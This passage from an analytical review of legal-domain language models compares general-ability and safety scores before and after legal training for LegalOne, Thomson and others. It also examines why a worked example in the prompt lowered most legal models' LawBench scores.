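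The Korean training used plain legal text, which contains rules but few statements that a rule is missing, whereas Demir's training included many questions whose correct answer was "none". The Canadian model CLeAR-4B, which often gave unsupported citations when it didn't have the act, had always had the act during training. Developers can probably prevent much of this overconfidence by including training questions that the supplied law doesn't answer. It is uncertain how widely this applies, because Demir trained the model only once and tested it on the same type of question.

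### Forgetting in LegalOne

Li and colleagues tested LegalOne outside law on GSM8K (school mathematics word problems), Math500 (harder mathematics problems) and C-Eval (a multi-subject Chinese exam). The table gives the scores after different stages of training.

| Test | Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Fine-tuning only | 62.6 | 74.7 | 84.0 |
| GSM8K | Mid-training, then fine-tuning | 49.0 | 77.7 | 83.7 |
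| GSM8K | All three stages | 49.6 | 81.4 | 85.9 |
| Math500 | Fine-tuning only | 24.6 | 33.4 | 60.6 |
| Math500 | Mid-training, then fine-tuning | 26.8 | 61.0 | 65.6 |
| Math500 | All three stages | 33.6 | 63.8 | 73.2 |
| C-Eval | Fine-tuning only | 45.0 | 41.7 | 69.3 |
| C-Eval | Mid-training, then fine-tuning | 38.8 | 59.4 | 65.0 |
| C-Eval | All three stages | 46.7 | 62.1 | 70.7 |

Adding mid-training lowered the smallest model's score by nearly 14 points on GSM8K and six on C-Eval. Li and colleagues suggest that a small model lacks the capacity to hold both the new legal knowledge and its older general knowledge, and they recommend specialising larger models. However, the largest model also lost four points on C-Eval at this stage.

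The middle model improved on all three tests, and its Math500 score rose from 33.4 to 61.0. Legal training may not explain the gain in mathematics, because the general text in the mid-training material included MathPile, a collection of mathematical writing. The version with fine-tuning alone was also oddly weak, scoring lower on C-Eval than the much smaller 1.7B model. Mid-training may have prevented some failure in fine-tuning that had little to do with law or mathematics.

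Reinforcement learning then raised all nine scores, although it used only legal tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this to the logic that law shares with other subjects, but practice in completing a long chain of reasoning and stating a clear answer could have had the same effect.

These comparisons show what each stage added or removed, but not how much the finished models lost overall. Measuring that would require scores for the original Qwen3 models on the same tests. LegalOne-8B's 85.9 on GSM8K would be a clear loss if the official Qwen3-8B scored 95, but a gain if it scored 80. The tests also omit advanced coding, which the developers gave low priority so they could concentrate on legal reasoning.

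### Before and after in German and American law

Bashir and colleagues did compare their models with the originals. They used ARC, a set of school science questions with a German version, and the general benchmark MMLU. These are the results for the better of their two training sets, the one with graded questions:

| Test | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, easy | 82.1 → 81.2 | 83.7 → 85.8 |
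| ARC, hard | 51.9 → 52.3 | 60.8 → 63.7 |
| ARC, German | 40.2 → 38.5 | 48.2 → 50.1 |
| MMLU | 68.1 → 67.1 | 71.6 → 71.0 |

No score fell by more than 1.7 points, and Gemma improved on every version of ARC. But the training was gentle. It left the original parameters frozen, used fewer than 24,000 questions and had a peak learning rate one-thirtieth of that in LegalOne's mid-training. The results show that developers can add some legal skill with little forgetting, but not whether this would hold for training on billions of tokens.

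Thomson is a harder test because its developers changed all of its parameters. The table includes Snowdon, the intermediate version with adjusted values but no legal training.

| Ability | Qwen3.5-397B (base) | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 95.5 | 94.0 |
| Reasoning | 66.6 | 66.8 | 68.4 |
| Instruction following | 85.6 | 87.3 | 91.4 |
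| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |

Of the nine general abilities that Chen and colleagues tested, six improved and three declined. Coding fell by four points, but the model lost three of those before legal training began. The whole loss in factuality also came from the adjustment to the model's values, and later stages recovered part of it. The smaller Thomson shows a similar pattern in coding, scoring 37.4 compared with 39.8 for its base and 35.6 for the small Snowdon. Legal training therefore seems to account for little of these declines.

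Chen and colleagues claim to have almost eliminated forgetting, and this is roughly right for these general abilities. The average over all nine rose from 73.5 to 76.7, though most of that gain came from long documents. Without long documents, the average still rose from 76.0 to 76.9, with no sign of widespread loss.

Their safety results are less reassuring than the average suggests. The average rose from 71.4 to 83.6 because the political neutrality score jumped from 51.5 to 97.3. The robustness score fell from 66.7 to 60.3, and the score for adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, fell from 95.9 to 93.4. The robustness loss also came with the adjustment to the model's values, which lowered the score to 42.2 before later training recovered most of the loss.

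### When a worked example makes a model worse

In LawBench, adding a worked example to the prompt lowered the overall scores of seven of the nine legal models, although an example should help a model or at least do no harm. The two exceptions were the versions of LaWGPT, whose scores were already so low that they could not fall much further.

| Model | Type | No example | One example | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
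| GPT-4 | General | 52.35 | 53.85 | +1.50 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | General | 37.00 | 38.99 | +1.99 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-13B | General | 14.64 | 12.11 | −2.53 |
| Fuzi-Mingcha | Legal | 33.05 | 28.78 | −4.27 |
| ChatLaw-13B | Legal | 32.76 | 32.63 | −0.13 |
| Wisdom-Interrogatory | Legal | 31.41 | 27.74 | −3.67 |
| HanFei | Legal | 29.71 | 24.91 | −4.80 |

Fei and colleagues suspect that training mainly on legal instructions damaged these models' general ability to follow instructions. One comparison fits this. Adding an example to the prompt raised Baichuan-7B's score from 15.1 to 21.2 but lowered the score of Wisdom-Interrogatory, the legal model built from it. However, Baichuan-7B had not been trained to follow instructions, so the example also showed it how to answer.

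Other results fit the explanation less well. Some general chat models, including LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, also did worse with an example. Fuzi-Mingcha's changes were very uneven. Its score fell from 54.3 to 31.4 on summarising news, from 25.2 to 3.9 on finding the articles that apply to a criminal case, and from 19.6 to 2.4 on identifying the point in dispute, but rose from 22.2 to 33.0 on naming the article that governs a short scenario.

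Fuzi-Mingcha may have learnt to treat each prompt as a single case, and so mixed up the example with the question. If it had become bad at following instructions, its scores would probably have fallen more evenly across tasks. Cut-off prompts can't explain the fall in summarisation, because the example and the news report together averaged only about 880 characters. Fei and colleagues released the models' answers, so a researcher could check whether Fuzi-Mingcha had copied from the examples.

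The evidence on newer models is mixed. Thomson's score for instruction following rose by almost six points, and the smaller version's by half a point, so legal training need not harm this ability. Following an instruction is not quite the same as learning from an example. The Korean experiment suggests that legal training can harm instruction following, since the prompt told the models when to choose "cannot be answered" and they chose it less often after legal training.

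Running LegalOne-8B and the official Qwen3-8B on LawBench, with and without an example, would be a more direct test. If the example helped Qwen3-8B and hurt LegalOne-8B, the problem that Fei and colleagues noticed in 2023 would still occur with much stronger base models.
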